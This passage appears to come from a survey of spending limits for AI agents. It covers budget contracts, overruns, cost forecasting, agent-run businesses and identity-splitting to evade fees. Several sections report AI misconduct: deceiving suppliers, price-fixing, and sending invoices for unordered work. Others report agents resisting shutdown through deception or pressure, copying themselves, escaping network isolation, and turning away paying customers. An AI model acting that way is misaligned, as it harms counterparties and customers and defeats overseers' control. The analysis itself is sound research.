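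Agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 for agents without them. The contracts may have caused this drop, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and 70 problems are too few to tell a real loss from chance. Even so, agents with contracts used far fewer tokens per solved problem, about 6,500 compared with about 58,000.

In the research experiment, a coordinating agent divided the budget among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. The zero violations mean only that these three budgets never added up to more than the total. An agent could still exceed its own share, and one with 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If all three had exceeded their budgets in the same proportion, they could have used 140,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget without a violation. The reports varied less in quality under contracts,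 but much of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract.

In the 30-second mode of the puzzle experiment, 26 percent of the runs ran out of time and 30 percent failed. If every timeout counted as a failure, the agents solved about 95 percent of the puzzles they had time to finish, almost the same share as in the 90-second mode. In that case, the lower success rate was due more to the shorter limit than to the lack of extended reasoning. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while its counterpart with a contract finished the task.

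### Checking the whole plan before it starts

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) applies the conservation rule to the entire plan before any agent calls a model. The software lists which agents will pass work to which others, then goes through the list once, comparing every delegated budget with the budget above it. If delegated budgets exceed the budget above them anywhere in the plan, no agent starts.

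They contrast this with Agent Contracts, which they say enforces conservation only after agents have consumed resources. That is a little unfair, since Ye and Tan check each budget when one agent hands it to another. But the timing matters. Suppose the data agent in the $5 example plans to pass on $2.50 from its $2 budget. Agent Contracts would block this only when the data agent tried it, and by then the consultant's agent might have spent its own $1.80. The advance check would reject the plan before any money was spent. It covers only sub-agents already in the plan, so an agent that decides halfway through to hire help needs a new check.

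Budgets in this system limit rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. In the paper's example, a coordinator divides its budget for each of these among a researcher, a coder and a tester.

| Resource | Coordinator's budget | Total for the three sub-agents | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
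| Seconds | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The software accepts this plan because no total exceeds the budget. But the rule also counts the coordinator's own consumption, and the coordinator has no rounds or tool calls left. It could not take a single step, even though it still has two thirds of its tokens, because an agent has to stop when any one of its resources runs out. The rule also adds up the seconds used by agents that run in parallel, so it can reject a plan that would have finished in time.

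Talluri and colleagues prove that total consumption can't exceed the coordinator's budget, however often agents retry. The proof applies the reasoning of the $5 example from the bottom of the chain to the top. It assumes that every tool call has a known, fixed cost and that a tracker keeps each agent within its own budget. When costs vary, the guarantee applies only to the average. A job that is equally likely to cost $4 or $6 meets a $5 budget on average but exceeds it about half the time. The assumption about the tracker can also fail, as it did in Ye and Tan's experiment when an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000.

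The tracker takes 0.65 microseconds per check, which is negligible beside a model call of a second or more. Talluri and colleagues measured this in a mock coding environment, so they showed that the check is fast, but not how often it prevents an overrun in practice.

### Overruns that users have reported

Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026 is the best record of what goes wrong in working software. Khan searched the projects' public GitHub issue trackers, where users report faults, for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

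Two people independently labelled each entry as a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number 63 comes from a separate grouping by Khan, so this agreement does not directly confirm it. By the labels alone, 82 of the entries are faults. Khan also warns that the distinction between an unfixed fault and a feature request is partly a matter of convention.

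The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects that either offered a budget setting or already had a report of excessive cost, and no one knows how many agents ran without trouble. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without those conditions and found suitable reports in 12. But this count treats a project with rare overruns the same as one with frequent overruns.

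Khan sorted all 110 entries by main cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature at all | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflated the prompt | 6 |

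These numbers are approximate. When a second person sorted the same entries, agreement was only 0.44 because the causes overlap. For example, an agent that retries also tends to send a longer prompt each time. The order may well be right, since retries are well ahead of the other causes, but small differences between causes mean little.

Most losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lost $235 in four days to a loop. The $47,000 loss in GetOnStack's story is about 22 times the largest in the catalogue, which is another reason not to treat it as typical. Companies that lose a lot may, however, prefer not to report it on a public website. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two, but only after it had cost at least one user money.

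### The delegation test

Khan reproduced the race between sub-agents with three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 working simultaneously for one parent. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so the budget covered only two. The software that reserved money in advance set aside 31 units per call. The sub-agents had a fixed task and could not adapt to the budget.

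| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to give the same answer every time, so the 30 runs of each method are practically repetitions of one run. They show how the race works, but not how often it happens. With a budget of 69 units or more, the version without a lock would have stayed within the limit by luck.

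Both safe methods did less work than the budget allowed. With the lock, one sub-agent reserved 31 units, and the 29 left over were too few for another reservation, although a second call would have cost only 23. If the other sub-agents had waited instead of giving up, the first call would have returned 8 units, leaving 37, enough to start one more. Under the split, each sub-agent had 20 units, less than the cost of any call, so none could make one. Dividing a small budget among many agents can therefore prevent overspending but also prevent any work from being done.

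The lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's remedy is a small library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that each budget has exactly one owner. A program that copies a budget, or keeps using one after handing it to a sub-agent, does not compile, so the programmer finds the mistake before running the software. The library has no advantage with a single agent, where a four-line Python counter did just as well. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so most of today's agents would have to rely on locks.

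### The price of a safe reservation

A reservation protects the budget only if it covers the actual cost, so the software has to assume a long answer and add a margin. Khan's standard method reserves four to six times what calls cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raises the average.

Unspent reserved money is released after the call, but other calls can't use it until then. If a call costs 10 cents and the software sets aside 50, ten simultaneous calls tie up an entire $5 budget to spend $1. In Khan's trial with a Rust agent framework called Rig, the cap was 5 cents for 40 small tasks. The agent completed 22, and the software refused the other 18 with almost a cent left, enough for about five more at the average cost. A company that pays its provider in advance also needs more cash to cover the reservations.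 Khan estimates that 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would need $3,000 of reservations for $500 of use.

More accurate estimates reduce the waste. A version that learns from earlier calls brought the median down to 2.1 times the real cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. That delay is tolerable for overnight work but would annoy a customer talking to the agent.

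Reasoning models are harder to cap. They generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers charge for those too. According to Khan, the usual limit on answer length does not cover these tokens, so a call can cost more than the worst case the software reserved for. For example, if the software allows 1,000 tokens for an answer at $10 per million, it reserves 1 cent. If the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the call costs 21 cents. Khan has seen first estimates for such models miss by a factor of ten, and recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control, with reservation as a backup. This weakens the case for reservation considerably, because reasoning models are the ones people most want to use for long, independent work.

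Every cap on the customer's side also depends on the provider's usage figures. If the provider reports too few tokens, or the final count for a cancelled call never arrives, the remaining budget looks larger than it is. Comparing the records with the invoice would reveal this, but only later.

### Limits in force at providers and banks

Several providers now enforce limits on their own servers, where a fault in the customer's program can't switch them off. OpenAI lets customers set a maximum number of tokens for each call and a spending limit for a whole organisation. Anthropic has spending limits for each workspace, a subdivision of an account. Amazon's cloud service can automatically withdraw access when an account goes over budget, and its Bedrock platform can do the same for a session. Khan considers these limits stronger than anything a customer can build. But they can't divide a session's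 budget among its agents or add up what one owner spends with several providers, so Khan recommends using them as an outer limit around budgets for individual agents.

The software companies use to build agents has weaker controls on spending. Ye and Tan compared eight common frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight could limit steps and running time, and all had at least partial limits on tokens. None had budgets in dollars or a rule for dividing a budget among sub-agents.

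Banks have begun to cap what their agents can do. In December 2025, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) recommended resource caps against runaway agents as one of several concrete rules for banks. After security incidents at AI companies in mid-2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized American banks were restricting the agents they had built themselves. In the version published by Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, one source says that banks limit how long an agent may keep working and how much work it may do, to reduce both the cost and the damage if something goes wrong. The report names no bank that has set such limits and gives no figures, so it suggests that banks are moving toward caps but doesn't establish that they share a common standard.

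A time limit has one advantage over a spending limit: it can be enforced without estimating what the next call will cost. But it is cruder, because it allows an agent the same ten minutes whether the agent is waiting for a database or sending thousands of requests. That may be why banks also limit volume.

Stopping an agent can do harm if other work depends on it. The banks are therefore testing backup processes for lending, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down, according to Hindustan Times. The consultant's agent can stop in the middle of a freight report without much damage, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a loan from one system to another may leave the records wrong in both. A sensible cap for such work would reserve enough budget to finish the current step.

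### Money spent and the purpose of spending it

A cap limits how much an agent spends but not what it does with the money. The incidents that alarmed the banks had little to do with overspending. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A cap would have prevented this only if the models had hit it before finding a way in. The banks therefore put most of their effort into controlling which systems an agent can reach and which passwords it holds.

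Of the seven parts of an agent contract, the list of permitted tools and the success criteria come closest to covering purpose, and neither can be derived from the budget. If the data agent in the $5 example spends 80 cents on a sub-agent that copies records from a website whose owner has forbidden copying, every agent in the chain is still within its budget. The consultant can see from the accounts that the report cost less than $5, but has to check what the sub-agent did to find out about the copying.

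## How agents behave when money is short

A cap limits the owner's loss but doesn't ensure that the agent spends the money well. If the Rotterdam consultant's agent spends its whole $5 on a report that was hopeless after the first dollar, the consultant still has no report. To spend a limited budget well, an agent has to estimate what the rest of the job will cost, and stop or change course before the money is gone. Researchers call this ability budget awareness.

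### Forecasting the cost of a job

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested budget awareness in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3 235B. They used four kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
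| SWE-bench | Repairs reported faults in real software | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Buys and stores stock over 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space |

Each model first did the task without a limit. Lin and colleagues then replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer that it could not finish within the limit. On runs that succeeded, a range scored zero if it missed the true figure; otherwise it scored 1 minus its width divided by the true figure. If the agent went on to use 800 tokens, a range of 600 to 900 scored 0.63, while 100 to 1,500 scored zero because it was too wide to help with planning.

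Models that were good at a task were not reliably good at forecasting its cost. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most problems (75.8 percent), but its forecast ranges contained the true cost only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues put the correlation between the two skills at about 0.35. They apply this figure to the ranges in one place and to the yes-or-no forecasts in another, but the published results give roughly 0.45 for either. The correlation can fairly be called weak, but only 15 pairings of model and task have a success rate, so its exact value means little and even 0.45 could be due to chance.

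In all 20 pairings, the models' estimates were too low more often than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They mostly stopped doing so in the last fifth.

Lin and colleagues describe this as continuing to spend on tasks that are unlikely to succeed. But the agents had no budget to respond to while they worked, and they made the forecasts afterwards. The experiment shows that models are slow to recognise a failing task, but not how they would behave as a real balance ran down.

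Even late warnings have some use. If software had stopped each run at the first "impossible" warning, it would have saved between 28 percent (Opus) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this saves money overall depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 40 of the consultant's 100 reports fail after using $5 each. Halving that waste saves $100, but losing three good reports that would have sold for $40 each costs $120 in sales.

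Training improved yes-or-no forecasts of feasibility more than it improved cost ranges. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on Sokoban. Training on correct examples raised the accuracy of its feasibility forecasts from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Training on examples and then with reinforcement learning raised the share of its ranges that contained the true cost from 10.5 to 47 percent. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, because the model either declared everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

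The same model reached 78.5 percent on warehouse costs, so 47 percent is not a general ceiling, but it scored zero on SWE-bench. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another, so an owner would probably have to train an agent separately for each kind of job.

### Showing the agent its balance

An agent can also waste a budget by leaving most of it unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents hard research questions and a maximum number of searches and page visits. These agents worked under the limit and could respond to it. The figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

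| Version | Searches allowed | Searches used | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Balance shown | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the budget tenfold increased accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. With 100 searches available, the standard agent stopped after about 14 because it had concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. Liu and colleagues then added a short note after every step showing the budget used and remaining. With this note, an agent limited to 10 searches did as well as the standard agent with 100, for 31 percent less money. When the agent with the note was also allowed 100 searches, it got 14.6 percent right.

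The improvement held for three models on three sets of questions but never exceeded 2.6 points. The software also advised the agent on how to search at each budget level, so the balance alone may not account for the whole gain. Even so, this is a cleaner test than Ye and Tan's programming experiment, which showed agents their budget and cut the number of rounds at the same time.

### When an empty account means shutdown

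In those experiments an agent that ran out of budget simply failed a task. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, raised the stakes. They put six identical agents in a simulated world for up to 25 days and gave each 38 units of energy. An agent's energy changed each day as follows, and at zero its participation ended:

energy tomorrow = energy today − 3 − 0.08 × model calls + pay for solved tasks + gifts received − gifts sent

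Each day, agents could solve three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked their solutions. Agents could also send messages, transfer energy, vote and stand for office. The main comparison covered 12 worlds, six with agents running on GPT and six with agents running on DeepSeek.

Solving all three puzzles would have paid for all six agents, but the agents solved only 62 puzzles across the 12 worlds. At the average rate of 23 model calls a day, living cost about 4.9 units a day. An agent that never earned anything would therefore last less than eight days, while the average agent lasted 11.

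The agents made 86 transfers, including loans. In 32 cases, a transfer gave an agent enough to pay a next daily charge it could not otherwise have paid, and 30 of the recipients were still running after they paid it. The gifts averaged 1.6 units, or a third of a day's costs. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

Negotiation centred on access to work. In half the worlds, the agents elected one agent to hand out the puzzles. One candidate promised a voter one of the three slots, won, gave the slots to others, and later admitted breaking the promise. In the other half, the election winner had only a title, software assigned the work at random, and no agent made such promises. Giving winners control over assignments increased inequality and led them to assign themselves more work. It also reduced the number of days with unassigned work and shortened the longest period any agent went without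 a task.

The researchers supplied the transfer function, the elections and the office, but left the strategy to the agents. The prompts contained no economic instructions but did tell agents to survive. Removing the survival instruction in four further worlds made little difference to the rescues. Because language models learn from text full of loans and election promises, the experiment shows that they use such arrangements when the rules make them worthwhile, but not that they would invent them.

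Zhang and Shang also ran a world without puzzles, where the agents talked and voted but transferred nothing. They conclude that exchange needs production. That conclusion rests on one world, where every agent still had energy when it reached a separate limit on model calls and stopped, so a gift of energy could not have kept any of them running.

A better test kept the energy balance visible but removed its consequences. In four such worlds, nobody shut down, and transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but promises of work rose from 9 to 36. The threat of running out therefore seems to explain the transfers but not the competition for work. But nearly all of the fall in transfers came from GPT worlds, and all of the rise in promises came from DeepSeek worlds. With no shutdowns, agents also lived longer and so had more elections in which to make promises.

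### Running a business from a fixed balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has run the longest series of trials with a limited balance. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The $500 covers only 250 days of fees, so the agent has to sell something to reach the end of the year. According to the prompt, only the final bank balance counts. The agent doesn't pay for its own model calls.

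Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. None colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Earlier models behaved similarly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper rival distributor and was the only one of three competing models to initiate price-fixing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another trial, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

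The trials give little evidence that the small starting balance caused this conduct. Every model starts with the same $500, so there is no richer group for comparison, and the three models in September ended with 18 to 29 times that amount. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies because it saw "an opportunity to profit", which does not suggest that it was worried about bankruptcy. The instruction to maximise the balance is a likelier cause. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* accordingly recommends that companies attach explicit limits to such instructions, such as a ban on false claims to suppliers. Running the same trial with $500 and with $50,000 would separate the two explanations.

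Trials with real money have had similar results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers for work they had not ordered, and Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them repeated advertisements. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. The seven models still had 83 percent of their money at the end. Qwen sent the invoices because it had reached its email limits, not because it was running out of cash.

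A fixed balance can also make an agent too cautious. In a December trial by Andon Labs, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours under rules that banned unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales and turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. The losses for individual businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give the same averages. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model could run a business for longer than three days.

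The models also differed in honesty, although they had the same money and rules. Gemini 4 Neon, which lost the most, twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date.

A limited balance did not make early models careful either. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a model in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office in 2025. The first models gave goods away and refused good deals, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*, but by the end of the year newer ones ran the machine at a profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the second phase changed the model, instructions, tools and roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the improvement.

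### Should agents pay their own way?

In all these business trials, someone else paid for the model. Under Xu's proposal for agents without owners, each agent would pay all its running costs, including the wages of sub-agents, from its earnings. Code could reserve a fixed share of income for each cost and keep a minimum balance. Agents would also deposit their own money to pay for any damage, which would make dangerous behaviour expensive. The proposal is attractive because agents that waste money or produce nothing useful would go out of business without anyone having to supervise them.

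*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for such an agent to break even over a chosen period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are model calls, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Bottleneck Labs' agents were far from this point. They earned no revenue, while their model calls cost about $2,800, or $133 per agent per day. If they had paid for the calls themselves, their $300 would have lasted about two days.

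*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each model call reduced a budget, and an agent with an empty budget would stop running. The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The agents first earned independent income in mid-June, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5.

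Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The agents could solve problems set for them but were not yet good at finding their own work, and websites that require phone numbers and human verification left them few ways to earn. The shortage did lead the agents to save, wait and change strategy, which is some evidence of discipline but not evidence that they can support themselves.

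Critics worry about what else an agent might do to avoid running out of money. Their argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and stay switched on, because both help it achieve the goal. An agent that must earn its running costs needs to acquire money to stay switched on. Xu accepts that agents with money could pursue harmful subgoals, and suggests letting them buy computing but not human labour, requiring outside approval for large payments, and including an emergency stop. These rules would make the agent much less independent than Xu's proposal first suggests.

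Some experiments support the critics. Two of the *OpenLife* researchers had earlier run a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put survival before their assigned task and attacked competitors. In tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, agents tried to avoid shutdown, including through deception or pressure, and in a few cases tried to copy themselves to another machine. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), which reviews these tests, found no confirmed case of such behavior outside controlled research. The tests threatened agents with shutdown directly rather than with running out of money, so they don't show that having to earn money makes agents more likely to resist shutdown.

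*OpenLife* comes closest to a real test of the critics' fear. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents that they were artificial life. They saw no harmful escalation, resource capture or attempts to escape containment. But people monitored the agents, controlled their budgets and could halt any of them, and the researchers say the result does not guarantee safety. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had died. A critic could reasonably see this as preparation to survive a shutdown.

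For now, an agent's balance makes little difference to how easily it can be shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that an agent still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity, and closing either can stop it. Allen and colleagues warn that combining agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised computing could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", and want research into which of these threats are realistic. A useful experiment would run identical agents with and without the need to earn their costs, then try to shut both groups down. None of the studies here ran such an experiment, so critics have a plausible mechanism and evidence only of its separate parts. Supporters have not yet shown an agent that covers its own costs.

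### Which agents drop out

If agents must earn money to survive, those that remain will be the highest earners, which may not be the best behaved. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 engaged in less misconduct than its predecessors but also made less money. The post gives a technical reason that may explain part of the drop. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at such length that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. One model is too little to show that honesty reduces earnings, but if it does, a market that removes low earners would gradually remove honest agents.

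Less capable agents face a more obvious problem because they need more attempts. Lin and colleagues' results on SWE-bench work out at about 17 turns per repaired fault for Opus and 189 for Qwen3. If both had the same limit on turns, Qwen3 would run out far more often. A dollar limit could reduce that disadvantage, since a weaker model usually costs less per turn, but Qwen3 would be cheaper per repaired fault only if each turn cost less than an eleventh as much as one of Opus's. Its owner would also get less warning, because weaker models made more optimistic predictions about finishing.

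Competitors can make a shortage worse. Futurism reported that in an earlier Vending-Bench contest, Claude sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup. Zhang and Shang's agents helped one another instead, but a typical gift paid for only a few more hours.

An owner has no reason to keep paying for an agent that never finishes anything, so dropping out is not always a loss. But the six agents in each of Zhang and Shang's worlds started out identical, yet some ran out of energy sooner than others. An agent that missed the first few puzzles had less energy left for the next ones, so early bad luck could force it out before it had a fair chance to show its ability.

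## How fees and limits are evaded

Simulated taxpayers learned to bunch their income to pay less tax, and real investors moved trades to the route with the lower rate. Agents and their owners have more ways to evade fees and limits than either group, because software is easy to copy, merge and rename. The evidence on evasion by agents is indirect. Some comes from auction theory, which assumes that bidders respond perfectly to every incentive. The rest comes from registries and payment systems whose users can respond freely but do not yet face a tax on exchanges between agents.

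### One owner, many agents

Suppose a government charges 25 cents per exchange but exempts each agent's first 100 exchanges a year, to spare small users. An owner whose agent makes 1,000 exchanges in a year owes $225. If the owner splits those exchanges evenly among ten copies of the agent, the owner owes nothing. This is identity splitting, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, and it can defeat any rule that treats each agent separately. Under a cap of 60 price enquiries per agent, an owner with ten agents can make 600, and someone who signs up ten times for a scheme that gives every user 100 credits gets 1,000.

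New identities are already cheap to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for public registries that record agents' identities and customer reviews on three blockchains. By mid-May 2026 the registries held more than 170,000 agents, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the 32,000 identities. The registries forbid owners to review their own agents, yet 59 to 91 percent of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated false identities. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

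An owner who runs many agents isn't necessarily evading fees or limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for deploying agents across organisations, reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an average of about 88 each. A tax office that sees only the agents can't tell whether a company has a good reason to run that many.

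The simplest remedy is to drop the exemption. If T(n) is the tax on n exchanges, splitting never pays as long as

T(a + b) ≤ T(a) + T(b)

for any a and b. A flat 25 cents per exchange satisfies this, because the bill is the same for one agent or ten. A tax with an exemption doesn't, and neither does one whose rate rises with volume. The cost of this remedy is that the smallest users pay from their first exchange and heavy users can't face a higher rate. It also does nothing for caps, since ten caps always allow more than one.

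A tax office could keep the exemption by counting exchanges per owner, but it would need to know which agents share an owner. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, looked for common owners in 136.7 million payments made through x402 on the Base blockchain over 280 days. One clue is that several wallets received their first money from the same source. But a company that runs wallets for thousands of customers also funds them from one account. Treating that company as a single owner would make all its customers share one exemption, but if the tax office ignored the clue, it would miss owners who split their exchanges among wallets to claim extra exemptions.

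### Names, prices and deposits

Tomašev and colleagues would require proof of ownership before an agent can trade. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would need an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar chain from every agent to a responsible person, who bears any sanctions. The link to a person would have to still hold after an agent's identity is sold, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens.

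Requiring owners to identify themselves reduces privacy and restricts entry. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, warned that full identification would doom most internet applications, because people fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous. A register of agents could also link everything an owner's agents buy. People whose documents the register doesn't accept could not take part, while someone determined to split their activity across identities could still set up several companies or borrow friends' names.

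Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to verify only some participants' identities. The system first collects everyone's bids or votes, then asks selected identities for proof of who they are. Someone with several identities can provide proof for only one of them, and the system removes any that are asked and don't provide it. To prevent anyone from gaining by using several identities, the system must check at least two in every group of identities that would give a single owner an advantage.

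This saves a lot of checking in an election, where the losing side's votes need no proof, but it would save very little for the tax exemption. Thirty agents with five exchanges each appear exempt, but if they belong to one owner, the owner has made 150 exchanges and should pay tax. A full guarantee would therefore require questioning nearly everyone. Spot checks on agents close to 100 exchanges would take less work, but owners could respond by using more agents with fewer exchanges each.

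Each extra agent saves its owner up to $25 a year, so an annual registration fee of $25 per agent would remove the gain from splitting. But the fee would also cancel the benefit of the exemption. With no exemption and no fee, an agent that makes 100 exchanges would owe $25 and one that makes 20 would owe $5. With both, each pays $25. The government could make each owner's first registration free, but it would then have to verify owners again.

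Conitzer and Yokoo take the opposite approach, accepting the existing cost of a new identity and limiting what it can gain. If setting up another agent takes a dollar's worth of effort, an exemption of four exchanges is safe because it is worth only a dollar. The method depends on knowing that cost. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig (2023) points out that theorists have mostly assumed new identities are either impossible or free.

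Deposits are gentler than fees because honest agents get the money back. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pay a deposit before it may accept high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the victim or an insurance pool. The deposit has to be large compared with the gain from cheating. If a fraud brings in $300 and the overseer catches half of all cases, the deposit must exceed $600 for the fraud to lose money on average. A mistaken verdict would cost an honest owner that same deposit.

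Deposits are weaker against tax splitting. The ten copies behave well, so the owner gets the deposits back and loses only the interest. At 5 percent annual interest, a deposit would have to be $500 per agent to cost the owner $25 a year. A large company could easily set aside $5,000 for ten agents, but a student with one agent might not have $500.

Two recent designs keep identities easy to create but limit what false ones can achieve. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much honest buyers risk on any part of a network of trust, so a cheat who adds a hundred false identities to that part gains no extra credit. *Anduin* (2026) derives reputations from x402 payment records in a way meant to make them expensive to fake. Both protect buyers from sham sellers, but they wouldn't help a tax office deal with an owner who runs ten agents, because those agents serve real customers. Schemes that rely on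 connections also tend to shut out newcomers, whose accounts can look just like false ones.

### What rules can do without checking names

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using more than one identity. The idea comes from research on auctions that sell several goods at once. In the standard design, the goods go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. Honest bidding is then the best strategy, as long as everyone uses only one name.

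Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which a bidder gains by using two names. One bidder offers $100 for two goods together, and a second values the same pair at $80. The second bidder should lose, but enters under two names and bids $80 for each good. The two bids add up to $160, so both win. Each name pays only the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $20, so the bidder pays $40 in total. The seller receives half of what honest bidding would have brought in, and the goods go to the person who values them less.

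No clever redesign can remove the problem completely. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind always gives the goods to those who value them most. With invented numbers, the proof goes like this:

1. Ann would pay $10 for the first good, Carl $10 for the second, and Bea $14 for the pair. Ann and Carl should win. Ann would win even if she valued her good at just over $4, so an auction that rewards honesty can't charge her more than about $4. The same is true of Carl.
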